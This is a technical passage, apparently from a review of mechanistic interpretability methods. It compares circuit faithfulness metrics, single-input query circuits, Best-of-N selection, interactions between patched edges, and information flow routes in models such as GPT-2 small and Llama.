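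On question 1, removing the question barely changes the network's output, so an error of 0.14 produces a score above 2. On question 2, the network favours the correct option more strongly without the question than with it. The circuit falls short of the network by 0.08, but because the gap is negative, the score is 1.36, which looks like an overshoot. Wu and Barez treat question 3 as another example of instability, since the network already favours the correct option in the corrupted run. But the low score seems right here, because the network very strongly favours the correct answer while the circuit slightly favours the wrong ones.

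Even when averaged over 152 astronomy questions, $F$ fluctuated widely as the circuits grew, whereas its mean on IOI mostly stayed between 0 and 1. Dataset-level circuits can also score outside this range. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits for garden-path sentences, which readers tend to misinterpret at first. The circuit for one type of sentence scored 0.20, and the circuit for another scored 3.48.

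### A bounded score

Wu and Barez propose a replacement, Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF):

$$\text{NDF}(C; x) = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{M(x) - M_C(x)}{M(x) - M(x')}\right|,\ 1\right) = 1 - \min\big(|F - 1|,\ 1\big)$$

NDF penalises overshooting and undershooting equally and always lies between 0 and 1. A circuit scores 0 once its error is as large as the gap. The three circuits in the table score 0, 0.64 and 0 (Wu and Barez give 0.68 for the second), so the circuit with the smallest error now scores highest.

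Because NDF is cut off at 0, it doesn't show how badly a circuit fails. Questions 1 and 3 both score 0, although one circuit is off by 0.14 and the other by 1.09. NDF also still divides by the gap, so an error of 0.14 on question 3 would have given a score of 0.67. A score of 0 can therefore mean that the circuit is useless, or that it is nearly right on a question where the corruption changed little. Readers also need the gap and the raw error to tell which.

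An average NDF also hides how much scores vary between questions. A mean of 0.6 over ten questions could come from ten circuits that each score 0.6, or from six that score 1 and four that score 0. Because no circuit can score below 0, very bad circuits can't offset those that score well by chance. Wu and Barez found that randomly chosen circuits averaged about 0.1 to 0.2 on multiple-choice questions, so that range is the practical minimum for such questions.

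They also tested whether circuits with higher NDF are more useful. They used GPT-2 small and sentences like "The doctor said that", where the model strongly prefers "he" or "she" according to a stereotype. They made ten circuits per sentence and looked for gender-related features in the circuits with the highest and lowest NDF, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into more readable features. Setting these features to zero reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the highest-NDF circuits and 0.23 for the lowest-NDF circuits over 32 sentences. In probability, the reductions were 0.063 and 0.011 from a starting bias of 0.54, so even the features found through the highest-NDF circuits accounted for only a small part of the bias.

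Wu and Barez noticed that faithful circuits were easier to find when the model was more confident. The NDF formula alone could produce some of this effect, since a confident answer usually comes with a large gap, and a given error changes NDF less when the gap is large.

### Two ways to average

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 10 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, the circuit has 9 and −0.5, and the corrupted runs have 0 on both. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.9 on the first prompt and −1 on the second.

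$$\text{average of ratios} = \frac{0.9 + (-1)}{2} = -0.05 \qquad\quad \text{ratio of averages} = \frac{(9 - 0.5)/2}{(10 + 0.5)/2} \approx 0.81$$

The circuit falls short by exactly 1 logit on each prompt, but one calculation makes it look worthless and the other makes it look good. The mean NDF is 0.45, which differs from both results.

The ratio of averages is itself a weighted average of the single-input scores, with each prompt weighted by its gap:

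$$\frac{\sum_i \big(M_C(x_i) - M(x'_i)\big)}{\sum_i \big(M(x_i) - M(x'_i)\big)} = \sum_i w_i\, F(C; x_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{M(x_i) - M(x'_i)}{\sum_j \big(M(x_j) - M(x'_j)\big)}$$

The first prompt has about 95% of the weight here. This weighting makes the result stable, and it suits a researcher who wants to know how much of the total effect the circuit accounts for. But the result depends very little on prompts where the gap is small. The average of ratios counts every prompt equally, so one prompt with a tiny gap can dominate it.

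The choice made a real difference to the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, a ratio of averages. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test and found substantially higher percentages when they calculated one for each prompt and then averaged. (The made-up example goes the other way, so neither order is always the more generous.)

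They also measured the two name orders separately. The circuit systematically recovered more of the logit difference on BABA sentences than on ABBA sentences, which a single figure for the whole dataset did not show. One possible reason is that the circuit lacks edges the model needs for ABBA sentences.

Differences between individual prompts were larger still. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores that extreme are plausible only when the network's own logit difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual sentences. They argued that a good circuit's scores should also vary little between inputs, since otherwise very high and very low scores may cancel out to produce the average.

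Other details of the test also changed the score. Wang and colleagues described their circuit by its edges but tested it by replacing the activations of whole heads outside it with averages. When Miller and colleagues replaced only the edges outside the circuit, at the token positions Wang and colleagues had specified, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores were lower when the replacement activations came from a single corrupted sentence instead of an average, and higher when the average covered more corrupted sentences. Testing whole components instead of individual edges can also inflate results. In a copying task, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that keeping all the outgoing edges of each selected component raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

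### The worst inputs

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, also from 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for inputs on which known circuits fail. They tested the IOI circuit, the Greater-Than circuit and a circuit for completing Python docstrings. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, which made a million pairs. For each pair, they measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

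| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The worst IOI cases often involved a romantic object (a "kiss" or a "necklace"). Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. Averaging over a dataset tends to leave out components that matter on only a few inputs.

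For docstrings, seven of the ten worst pairs shared the same corrupted input. It contained a parameter called "file", and the circuit predicted "file" even though the clean input didn't contain it. The Greater-Than circuit did better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the model's. These cases were the worst because the clean input had a late starting year, which allows few answers, and the corrupted one had a year ending in "01", which allows nearly all of them.

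This test was harsher than the usual one. A corrupted IOI sentence normally differs from the clean one only in its names, but here it could also mention a different place and object, and activations from outside the circuit carried that information into the output. KL divergence also covers every token in the vocabulary, not just the two names. The high mean for IOI doesn't contradict the 87% Wang and colleagues reported, because the two figures measure different things.

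Random testing can limit how common bad inputs are, though it can't find the very worst one. Suppose we test a circuit on 1,282 randomly drawn pairs and find the divergence that 96% of them stay below. A formula derived by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso then lets us be 95% confident that at least 95% of all pairs stay below that value too. We would need about 31,000 pairs to make a similar statement about 99.9% of all pairs with 99.9% confidence. A guarantee for every input requires a proof instead of a random sample. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) concerns automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

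### What a single input cannot test

A single-input circuit has no held-out sentences to be tested on, so a high score shows only that the chosen edges can reproduce the output on the sentence used to find them. They may not do so by a rule that would work on any other sentence. The risk of a misleading score is greater when a researcher tries many circuits and keeps the best, as in Wu and Barez's Best-of-N search, because the highest of many scores is partly due to luck.

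A path through the network might push the output towards "Mary" whatever the sentence is about. "Mary" is the right answer in the running example, so a test that measures only how much of the logit difference remains would count this path as helpful. A test over a dataset with randomly assigned names would show that the path is useless.

Subtracting the corrupted run removes this particular error. Take a sentence where the right answer is "John" and the logit difference is 3 in favour of "John". About 1 of this comes from the fixed bias towards "John" that Nanda found in GPT-2 small. Now test an empty circuit, and suppose that the corrupted sentence gives no other reason to prefer either name. The bias is still there, so a score without a corrupted baseline is $1/3$. But the corrupted run has the same bias, and normalised faithfulness gives

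$$F = \frac{1 - 1}{3 - 1} = 0$$

In general, if every edge in a circuit carries the same activation in the clean and corrupted runs, the circuit reproduces the corrupted run and scores 0.

The corrupted input gives no such protection against a path that responds to the corruption for the wrong reason. For example, a path might favour "Mary" whenever any name appears twice. If the corrupted sentence has three different names, the path switches off and looks like a real part of the mechanism. Nanda's corruption changes the second "John" to "Mary", so a name still appears twice and the path carries the same signal in both runs, which would expose it. Testing one sentence against several corrupted versions therefore rules out more false explanations than testing it against one.

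Even then, the test wouldn't rule out some explanations. A path that suppresses whichever name comes just before "gave" would pass with any of these corruptions without comparing names. It would also give the right answer on other sentences of the same form, so adding more of them to the dataset wouldn't expose it, and only a sentence with a different structure could.

As with edge scores, a circuit only has to explain what the replacement activations change. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One edge carries information about token positions that the program needs but that is the same for every input. The circuit can leave out this edge if researchers replace its activation with one from another input, but not if they replace it with zeros. Similarly, Wu and Barez remove the text of exam questions, so their circuits mainly capture how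 the network relates the question to the options. They point out that relabeling the options from letters to numbers instead produces a circuit that mostly contains edges for matching labels.

Another check that can be run on a single input is to corrupt the circuit, leave the rest of the network clean and see whether the behaviour disappears. Wu and Barez found that it did, with scores close to those of random circuits. But it also disappeared for circuits that reproduced the behaviour poorly by themselves, so the check did little to separate good circuits from bad ones.

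### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, which only works if better circuits get higher scores. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, published in October, found that they often don't. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. On one set of 100 prompts, they measured faithfulness as negative KL divergence, $F_{\text{KL}}$. On another 100, they measured $Q$, usually the share of cases in which the circuit gave the same answer as the full network, mistakes included. For Greater-Than they counted valid year endings instead. If $B$ is the circuit with the higher $Q$ and $W$ the other one, faithfulness misranks the pair when

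$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F_{\text{KL}}(W) > F_{\text{KL}}(B)$$

They first created pairs of circuits by swapping some components of a known circuit for others from outside it, so the result could not be due to a search method. When activations were replaced with those from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of these pairs on four tasks in pretrained language models, including IOI and Greater-Than. Replacing activations with zeros gave much worse results. On Greater-Than, faithfulness then misranked 53.4% of pairs, and the circuit it ranked higher had a $Q$ on average 25.5 percentage points lower.

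Faithfulness misranked circuits from real search methods more often than the edited ones. Geng and colleagues compared circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a method that learns which edges to keep, and faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. These figures also come from the standard procedure of testing with activations from other prompts.

Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to what they call context distortion. Replacing the activations outside a circuit gives the components inside it inputs they wouldn't normally receive. A circuit that works well on these unusual inputs can then outscore one that reproduces the network's behaviour better. To test this, they restored some of the network's original signals in 100 cases of persistent misranking, which reversed the ranking in 96. They had selected these cases, so the result shows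 that distortion can cause misranking but not how often it does.

$Q$ is an imperfect measure too. Geng and colleagues also measure it with replaced activations, and it records only whether an answer matches. A circuit can come close to all the network's probabilities and still give a different answer when the top two are nearly tied, in which case preferring that circuit may be reasonable. Some of the losses were also tiny. When faithfulness wrongly ranked an edited IOI circuit above the published one, the average loss was 0.33 percentage points, or one answer in the 300 they tested. It is harder to dismiss the 333 misranked pairs of edited circuits, across the four tasks, that involved a loss of at least 5 points.

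All these rates are averages over prompts and may not hold for single-input circuits. The distortion arises in any test that replaces activations, including a test on one sentence. On one sentence, however, a circuit's answer either matches the network's or doesn't, so two circuits that both output "Mary" would tie on $Q$. A researcher would need other inputs to find out whether the worse circuit had scored higher on faithfulness.

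## Finding a single-input circuit by patching

Researchers were looking for the parts of an image classifier that matter for one image before they looked for circuits in language models. *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2018) studied VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Each of its layers outputs a set of channels, and each channel responds to some pattern in the image. The researchers gave every channel $k$ a gate $\lambda_k \ge 0$ that multiplies its output. For a single image $x$, they then looked for the gates $\Lambda$ that minimise

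$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f(x; \Lambda)\big) + \gamma \sum_k \lambda_k$$

The first term grows as the gated network's prediction moves away from the full network's, and the second pushes the gates towards zero. All gates start at 1, and 30 steps of gradient descent adjust them. The method keeps the gates from the step with the lowest loss, considering only steps that leave the network's top answer unchanged. The channels with open gates form the pathway for that image. The procedure never uses the correct label, so it also finds pathways for wrong answers.

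On average, about 13.5% of the channels remained. Simpler methods, which pruned the smallest weights or activations until the answer changed, left about 89%. When Wang, Su and colleagues switched off the 1% of channels with the largest gates in each pathway, about 0.13% of the network, accuracy fell from 71% to about 37%.

A pathway that preserves the answer may still misrepresent how the network reached it. Neurons in VGG-16 output zero whenever their total input is negative. Suppose a neuron receives +2 from one neuron and −3 from another. Its total input is −1, so it outputs zero. If we prune the neuron that sends −3, the total becomes +2 and the receiving neuron becomes active. The pruned network may then reach the right answer using a neuron that was inactive in the original.

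In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) used the 2018 method to select the top 10% of VGG-16's neurons for each of 1,000 images, and found that about 8% of the selected neurons had been silent on the image. When they used a pruning algorithm designed to expose this problem, about 69% were silent. They proposed selecting neurons by their contribution to the output instead, measured for instance as activation times gradient, which is zero for any silent neuron. EAP and EAP-IG similarly give a score of zero to any edge that carries the same activation in the clean and corrupted runs.

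### Query circuits

Wu and Barez presented query circuits at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Given one input and a limit on the number of edges, they look for the circuit that best reproduces the network's output on that input. They begin with the obvious method, which is to run EAP-IG on that input alone and keep the edges with the highest scores.

This works poorly even on IOI. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, single-input circuits recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while a dataset-level circuit of the same size recovered about 65%. The comparison somewhat favours the dataset-level circuit, because the 65% is measured over the whole dataset, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. Even so, one would expect a circuit made for a single sentence to outperform a dataset-level circuit on that sentence.

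Circuits for exam questions are much harder to find. On the astronomy questions in MMLU, Wu and Barez needed about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct before EAP-IG circuits did better than randomly chosen ones. Either the network uses about a quarter of its edges to answer such a question, or EAP-IG is choosing the wrong edges. Wu and Barez argue for the second explanation, for two reasons.

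Gradient noise can distort the scores of edges in a single-input circuit. The gradient of a deep network can change sharply between nearly identical inputs, so an edge that carries nothing useful may get a high score on one sentence by accident. Averaging over a dataset would remove most of this noise.

The other is that the effects of edges are not additive. EAP-IG scores each edge separately, but an edge with a high score may contribute little to a circuit that lacks certain other edges.

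Wu and Barez took the gradient at up to 1,000 points per question on the astronomy questions and saw no improvement. More points give a more exact average along the same path from the corrupted input to the clean one, but the method still scores each edge separately.

Running real patching on single sentences would show how much each problem matters, because it would remove the gradient noise but leave the second problem. Wu and Barez considered it too slow. ACDC, which uses real patching, took about five hours to find a circuit for one IOI sentence in GPT-2 Large, while EAP and EAP-IG took under ten seconds.

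### When two edges are redundant

Let $\Delta(A)$ be the fall in the logit difference when we corrupt all the edges in a set $A$ together. The interaction of two edges is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't account for:

$$I(e_1, e_2) = \Delta(\{e_1, e_2\}) - \Delta(\{e_1\}) - \Delta(\{e_2\})$$

Suppose two edges each carry a signal to a later component that the answer is "Mary". Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of the two signals, which are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If either signal is enough, the edges are redundant, and the logit difference might be $3\min(1, a+b)$. If both signals are necessary, it might be $3\max(0, a+b-1)$. The methods then give the following results, where each score is a fall in the logit difference.

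| | Either edge is enough | Both edges are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score of each edge, real patching | 0 | 3 |
| Score of each edge, EAP | 0 | 3 |
| Score of each edge, EAP-IG with five points | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Effect of corrupting both edges | 3 | 3 |
| Interaction | 3 | −3 |
| Logit difference if the circuit keeps only one | 3 | 0 |

When either edge is enough, patching one of them changes nothing because the other still delivers the signal. Both edges score zero and both stay out of the circuit. The faithfulness test then corrupts them together, and the whole effect disappears. EAP does no better, since the logit difference is flat at the clean input. EAP-IG does detect the redundant edges because it weakens both signals at once on the way to the corrupted input. (Keeping either edge would have been enough, so this network has at least two equally good circuits.)

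EAP-IG is more vulnerable to noise when both edges are needed. Suppose their true scores are equal and the cutoff is 1.8, but noise moves one score to 1.9 and the other to 1.7. The circuit then keeps only one edge and loses the entire effect. Small errors near the cutoff can therefore turn a good circuit into a useless one, which fits what Wu and Barez observed on single inputs.

Interactions arise because the network is nonlinear. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, derive an approximation for two edges that enter the same component at the same token position. If patching changes what the edges deliver by small amounts $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, then

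$$|I(e_1, e_2)| \approx |\delta_1^{\top} Q\, \delta_2|$$

where $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the component's input. If everything after that point were linear, $Q$ would be zero and the scores would add up exactly.

In real circuits, the interactions can be as large as the effects themselves. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured them for attention heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI sentences, using corrupted sentences with three unrelated names. Corrupting one name mover head in a clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29 on average, while restoring it in a corrupted run raised the difference by 2.58. The head can produce the answer, but in the clean run other components contribute so much that corrupting it has little effect.

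They also prove that the joint effect of corrupting any set of components equals the sum of the separate effects plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group in the set. The formula holds for a single input as well as for an average. Corrupting the 26 heads of the published IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and corrupting the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Corrupting all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than corrupting the circuit alone:

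$$4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52 \approx 3.68$$

The −2.52 is the interaction between the two groups. The heads outside the circuit shift the output towards the right answer by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong name by 1.08 when it is corrupted. On 860 of the 1,000 individual sentences, corrupting every head did less damage than corrupting only the circuit, so the pattern isn't a product of averaging.

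Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show that the interactions tend to shrink as the corrupted input's activations get closer to the clean ones. They measured this by comparing two rankings of the heads, one from corrupting each head in a clean run and one from restoring it in a corrupted run. On IOI, the rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted sentence swapped the names but only 0.51 when it used three new ones. Wu and Barez make a much bigger change by replacing the whole text of an exam question, so interactions may partly explain why exam questions are harder than IOI. But a milder corruption can miss relevant heads. With swapped names, a ranking of heads by their separate patching effects no longer placed any of the four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, in the top 26.

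### Best-of-N

Wu and Barez noticed that when EAP-IG failed to find a good circuit for one IOI sentence, the circuits it found for other IOI sentences sometimes worked well on the first. Their method, Best-of-N sampling, uses this observation.

1. Write several paraphrases of the input, usually nine.
2. Run EAP-IG separately on the original and on each paraphrase, which gives ten sets of edge scores.
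3. Build one circuit of the chosen size from each set.
4. Run all ten circuits on the original input and keep the one with the highest NDF, the faithfulness score that runs from 0 to 1.

The rationale is that EAP-IG's scores roughly separate important edges from trivial ones but are not accurate enough to pick a combination of edges that works. Each paraphrase shifts the scores a little, which gives another chance to find one. Wu and Barez compare these attempts to lottery tickets.

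The type of paraphrase depends on the task. For exam questions, the language model GPT-4o rewords the question and leaves the answer options unchanged. For sums such as "41+260+303+48+87=", the paraphrases list the numbers in a different order. For IOI, the "paraphrases" are nine other sentences chosen at random from the dataset, with different names and often a different setting. So a query circuit for a sentence about Mary and John may come entirely from scores measured on a sentence about two other people.

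Best-of-N has to compare ten circuits for every circuit size, so there are two faster variants for when many sizes are wanted. Interpolated Best-of-N starts from the largest circuit already found that is below the new size, then adds the highest-scoring edges from the next larger circuit until it reaches that size. BoN-CSM merges all the circuits found so far into a single ranking of edges, with those from the smallest circuits first. Neither needs another run of the model. Both gave less faithful circuits than full Best-of-N but did better than EAP-IG on the single input.

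The gains were large on exam questions from nine MMLU subjects. Circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, reached an average NDF of about 0.6, while plain EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges, more than half the network, to match that. An NDF of 0.6 still means a typical error of about 40% of the gap between the clean and corrupted outputs. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuits with 5,000 edges (0.3%) had an NDF of 0.4, which plain EAP-IG did not reach even with 300,000.

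Best-of-N takes longer, but the extra computing time doesn't explain the improvement. With nine paraphrases, finding and testing one circuit for an astronomy question took 132 seconds on average. EAP-IG with 500 gradient points took 120 seconds and still gave much worse circuits.

Wu and Barez also averaged the scores over the original and its paraphrases and built one circuit from the averages, as dataset-level methods do. This circuit was no better than one built from the original alone. They suggest that averaging lowers the scores of edges that matter only for the original wording. The result fits poorly with their account of gradient noise, since averaging ten sets of scores should have removed much of the noise. Either ten is too few, or losing edges specific to the question cancels the benefit, or noise is the smaller of the two problems.

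Even a good query circuit takes work to interpret. In one example, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to list the most active features at each node of a 100-edge circuit for the gender-bias sentence "The doctor said that". Early nodes mostly carried features related to doctors and medicine, male features became prominent from the middle layers on, and some late nodes carried male features but no female ones. However, the MLP block in layer 9 contained a feature related to women, although neither of the two nodes that fed it in the circuit did. The circuit may have left out an edge, or the autoencoders may have missed the feature.

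Query circuits also work only for answers one token long, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Explaining a whole paragraph would require combining results from many runs of the network, and nobody has worked out how to do that for query circuits.

### How much of the gain is selection

Best-of-N chooses a circuit by its NDF on the original input and then reports that same NDF. The score is still correct for that input, because running the circuit again would give the same result. But a high score may not mean that the circuit contains the edges the network used, because one of the N circuits could match the network's output by accident. If each of ten independent circuits had a 10% chance of doing so, at least one would match for $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, of inputs.

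Dataset-level studies can guard against this by testing on examples that weren't used for selection. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used 2,000 examples to rank components, another 2,000 to choose among circuits, and 1,000 for a single final test. All 96 chosen circuits came within 5 percentage points of the original model's accuracy on the examples used to choose them, and 91 did so on the final test. So even with thousands of examples, selection made a few circuits look better than they were.

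On IOI, nearly all of the gain probably comes from selecting the best of ten circuits. There is no reason to expect the scores from a random other sentence to suit this sentence better than its own scores do, and if a typical circuit from another sentence is no better, the improvement must come from selection. It is unclear whether the selected circuit wins by chance or because it happens to include the right combination of edges.

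Three control experiments by Wu and Barez help here. Each also makes ten circuits and keeps the best, but without paraphrases.

- Choosing all the edges at random gave an NDF of about 0.2 on astronomy questions until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges.
- Adding random noise to the original's edge scores produced some small, faithful circuits.
- Replacing 10% or 30% of the edges in the original's circuit at random also produced some.

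Ten attempts with 5,000 random edges were not enough to reach 0.6, so the candidates must already be reasonably good for selection to work. Noise and random replacement contain no information about the question, yet selecting among the circuits they produced still helped, so part of the gain on exam questions comes from selection alone. Paraphrases did better than either, which suggests that they vary the scores in a more useful way. The experiment lacks a control that uses a circuit from one randomly chosen paraphrase, without selection. This would separate the benefit of a new wording from the benefit of having ten tries.

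Wu and Barez argue against luck by pointing to the edges the circuits share. For one IOI sentence, they compared seven 500-edge circuits: the dataset-level circuit, one from the sentence itself and five from paraphrases of it. All seven shared 66 edges. Two random circuits of this size would share about eight edges, and seven would almost certainly share none. Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the one from the original sentence, so scoring only that sentence would have missed them. Across more sentences, the average overlap between circuits was about 0.3, and 30% to 50% of the edges in a query circuit were also in the dataset-level circuit.

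These figures are good evidence that EAP-IG finds some of the same structure from sentence to sentence, but much weaker evidence about the selection step. The 66 edges are in all seven circuits, including the less faithful ones, so they can't explain why one circuit scores higher than another. That must depend on the other 434 edges in each circuit. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording also changes edges more than nodes in larger models. In two models with 7 and 12 billion parameters, the overlap in nodes stayed above 45% when researchers reworded the rating instructions.

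Their second piece of evidence is that complement circuits, which contain every edge outside the query circuit, scored close to random whether or not the query circuit was faithful. Wu and Barez reply that when a circuit and its complement both score low, this means only that neither set of edges is sufficient on its own. That is a fair description, but it also means the test can't distinguish a lucky circuit from a correct one. The IOI measurements support the same conclusion, since removing only the circuit can do more damage than removing every head.

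The experiment on gender bias is stronger because it measures something other than the score used for selection. Ablating the gender features in each sentence's highest-NDF circuit reduced the bias more than ablating those in its lowest-NDF circuit. Wu and Barez repeated the comparison with only one circuit per sentence, so no selection was involved. Ablating the gender features reduced the bias by 0.91 logits in the 27 sentences with an NDF above 0.8 and by 0.32 in the other 23. The first group started with slightly more bias (3.4 logits against 3.1), but not enough to account for the difference.

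So NDF tracks something useful about a circuit. But comparing the best of ten circuits with the worst mainly shows that very poor circuits are less useful. Best-of-N is justified only if the best circuit beats the one from the original input, which a researcher would otherwise have used.

A researcher with one input could still hold back something other than inputs for testing. They could choose the circuit using one corrupted version of the question and test it with another, or choose it by the logit difference and then check the probabilities of all the options. A circuit that matched one number by luck would probably fail. These checks matter because choosing by faithfulness partly brings back the problem that Khakzar and colleagues found in image classifiers. Taking the candidates from contribution scores is a safeguard, but the final choice favors any circuit whose output matches, even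 if its components aren't doing what they did in the full network.

### Scoring components together

Best-of-N does not measure interactions between edges and relies on one of the ten combinations being right. Several studies from 2026 try to measure these interactions, but all of them work with datasets rather than single inputs, and most work with attention heads rather than edges.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for backup heads, such as the eight known heads in GPT-2 small that compensate on IOI when the three main name movers are disabled. Their method measures how much the output changes when each head is removed, first with the main heads in place and then without them, and ranks heads by how much this effect grows. This separates backups, which have a large effect only once the main heads are gone, from irrelevant heads, which have little effect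 both times.

Gong and colleagues measure success by the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head. Their method scored 0.94 and EAP-IG scored 0.58, while guessing would score 0.5. They also prove that no method that scores heads one at a time in the intact network can always succeed, since a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, gradient and patching effect. But their method requires the researcher to already know the main heads. When they started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage, its score fell to 0.40.

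Whether a single-input circuit should include dormant backups depends on the researcher's goal. A backup that does nothing while the network answers a question doesn't help produce that answer. But it matters to a researcher who wants to change the answer by disabling part of the circuit, because the backup may restore the original answer.

JuntaLearner, the method introduced in *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), doesn't need a known starting point. It gives every head an adjustable number that controls how likely the head is to be drawn. It repeatedly draws a set of heads, corrupts them together and measures how far the logit difference falls, then raises the numbers of heads that help produce large falls. The sets start large, to catch effects that appear only when several heads are corrupted together, and then shrink so that the method can tell the members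 apart. It can also hold some later heads at their clean activations to stop them compensating. In the IOI circuit, this reversed the ranking of two groups of heads. Under ordinary patching, the backups scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. When later heads could not compensate, the backups scored 0.60 and the name movers 1.16.

The effect on whole circuits was modest. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues scored faithfulness over 15 combinations of model and task, on a scale that favours small circuits. JuntaLearner with one fixed setting per model and real patching of one head at a time both averaged 0.59, while EAP-IG averaged 0.48. With settings tuned for each task, JuntaLearner reached 0.61. These results help to weigh Wu and Barez's two explanations. Real patching ignores interactions but has no gradient error, and it nearly matched JuntaLearner, which takes interactions into account.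 For heads and datasets, then, errors in the gradient estimate seem to reduce faithfulness more than ignoring interactions does. This could be different for edges, which are far more numerous, or for single inputs.

Tan and colleagues instead train a graph neural network, a model that passes information between connected parts of a graph, to recognise which edges belong to a circuit. It learns from small transformers whose circuits are known because researchers trained them to follow a given program. On 16 cases it had not seen, it ranked a circuit edge above a non-circuit edge about 95% of the time in the median case. A version that passed no information between edges reached 93%, so knowing about neighbouring edges added little. These transformers may be too easy a test. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues studied 129 programs of this kind, compiled directly into transformers, and found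 practically no interactions between a component and the rest of the network in 99 of them.

JuntaLearner could in principle train on a single pair of clean and corrupted inputs. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes on its slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. That would be practical for one important question, but not for every question a model receives. JuntaLearner would also choose heads by their effect on the same input later used to test them, so it would need the same extra checks as Best-of-N.

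## Tracing attention decisions in a single forward pass

Patching usually needs a second text to compare with the input, but some methods need only the input. They run the network once, store its activations, and use them with the network's weights to trace which components influenced which.

### Information flow routes

An early method of this kind comes from Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*. It relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. If the vector $y$ at some point in the network is the sum of incoming vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$, they score each one by how close it is to the total:

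$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_j = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\ 0\big)$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If $y = (3, 1)$ is the sum of $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the two vectors have importances of 0.75 and 0.25.

The search starts from the final vector at the last token. It keeps every incoming edge whose importance is above a threshold (0.03 or 0.04 for GPT-2 small), moves to the nodes those edges come from, and repeats until it reaches the input. Ferrando and Voita split each attention head's output into one vector per source token, so the routes show which tokens a head copied from. But they take the attention weights as given, so the routes don't show why the head attended to those tokens.

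The method took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 IOI sentences, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. It also works on any text. Ferrando and Voita ran it on 1,000 ordinary sentences in Llama 2-7B and found that heads attending to the previous token were nearly always among the most important in their layers.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, the routes were mostly heads from the published circuit, plus several that appeared for almost every sentence. The extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. The full routes include whatever the network needs for any prediction, while the subtraction isolates what is specific to IOI, as patching does.

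The score's weakness is that it does not measure how each vector affects the answer. Suppose the first entry of each vector has no effect on the choice between "Mary" and "John", and the second favours "Mary". If $y = (10, 1)$ is the sum of $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, then $(10, 0)$ gets 91% of the importance, although only $(0, 1)$ favours "Mary".

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes information flow routes as non-causal. The paper adapts the method to produce dataset-level circuits and measures their faithfulness at a range of sizes. The scores below are average distances from perfect faithfulness on IOI, so 0 is best.

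| Model | Random circuits | Information flow routes | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

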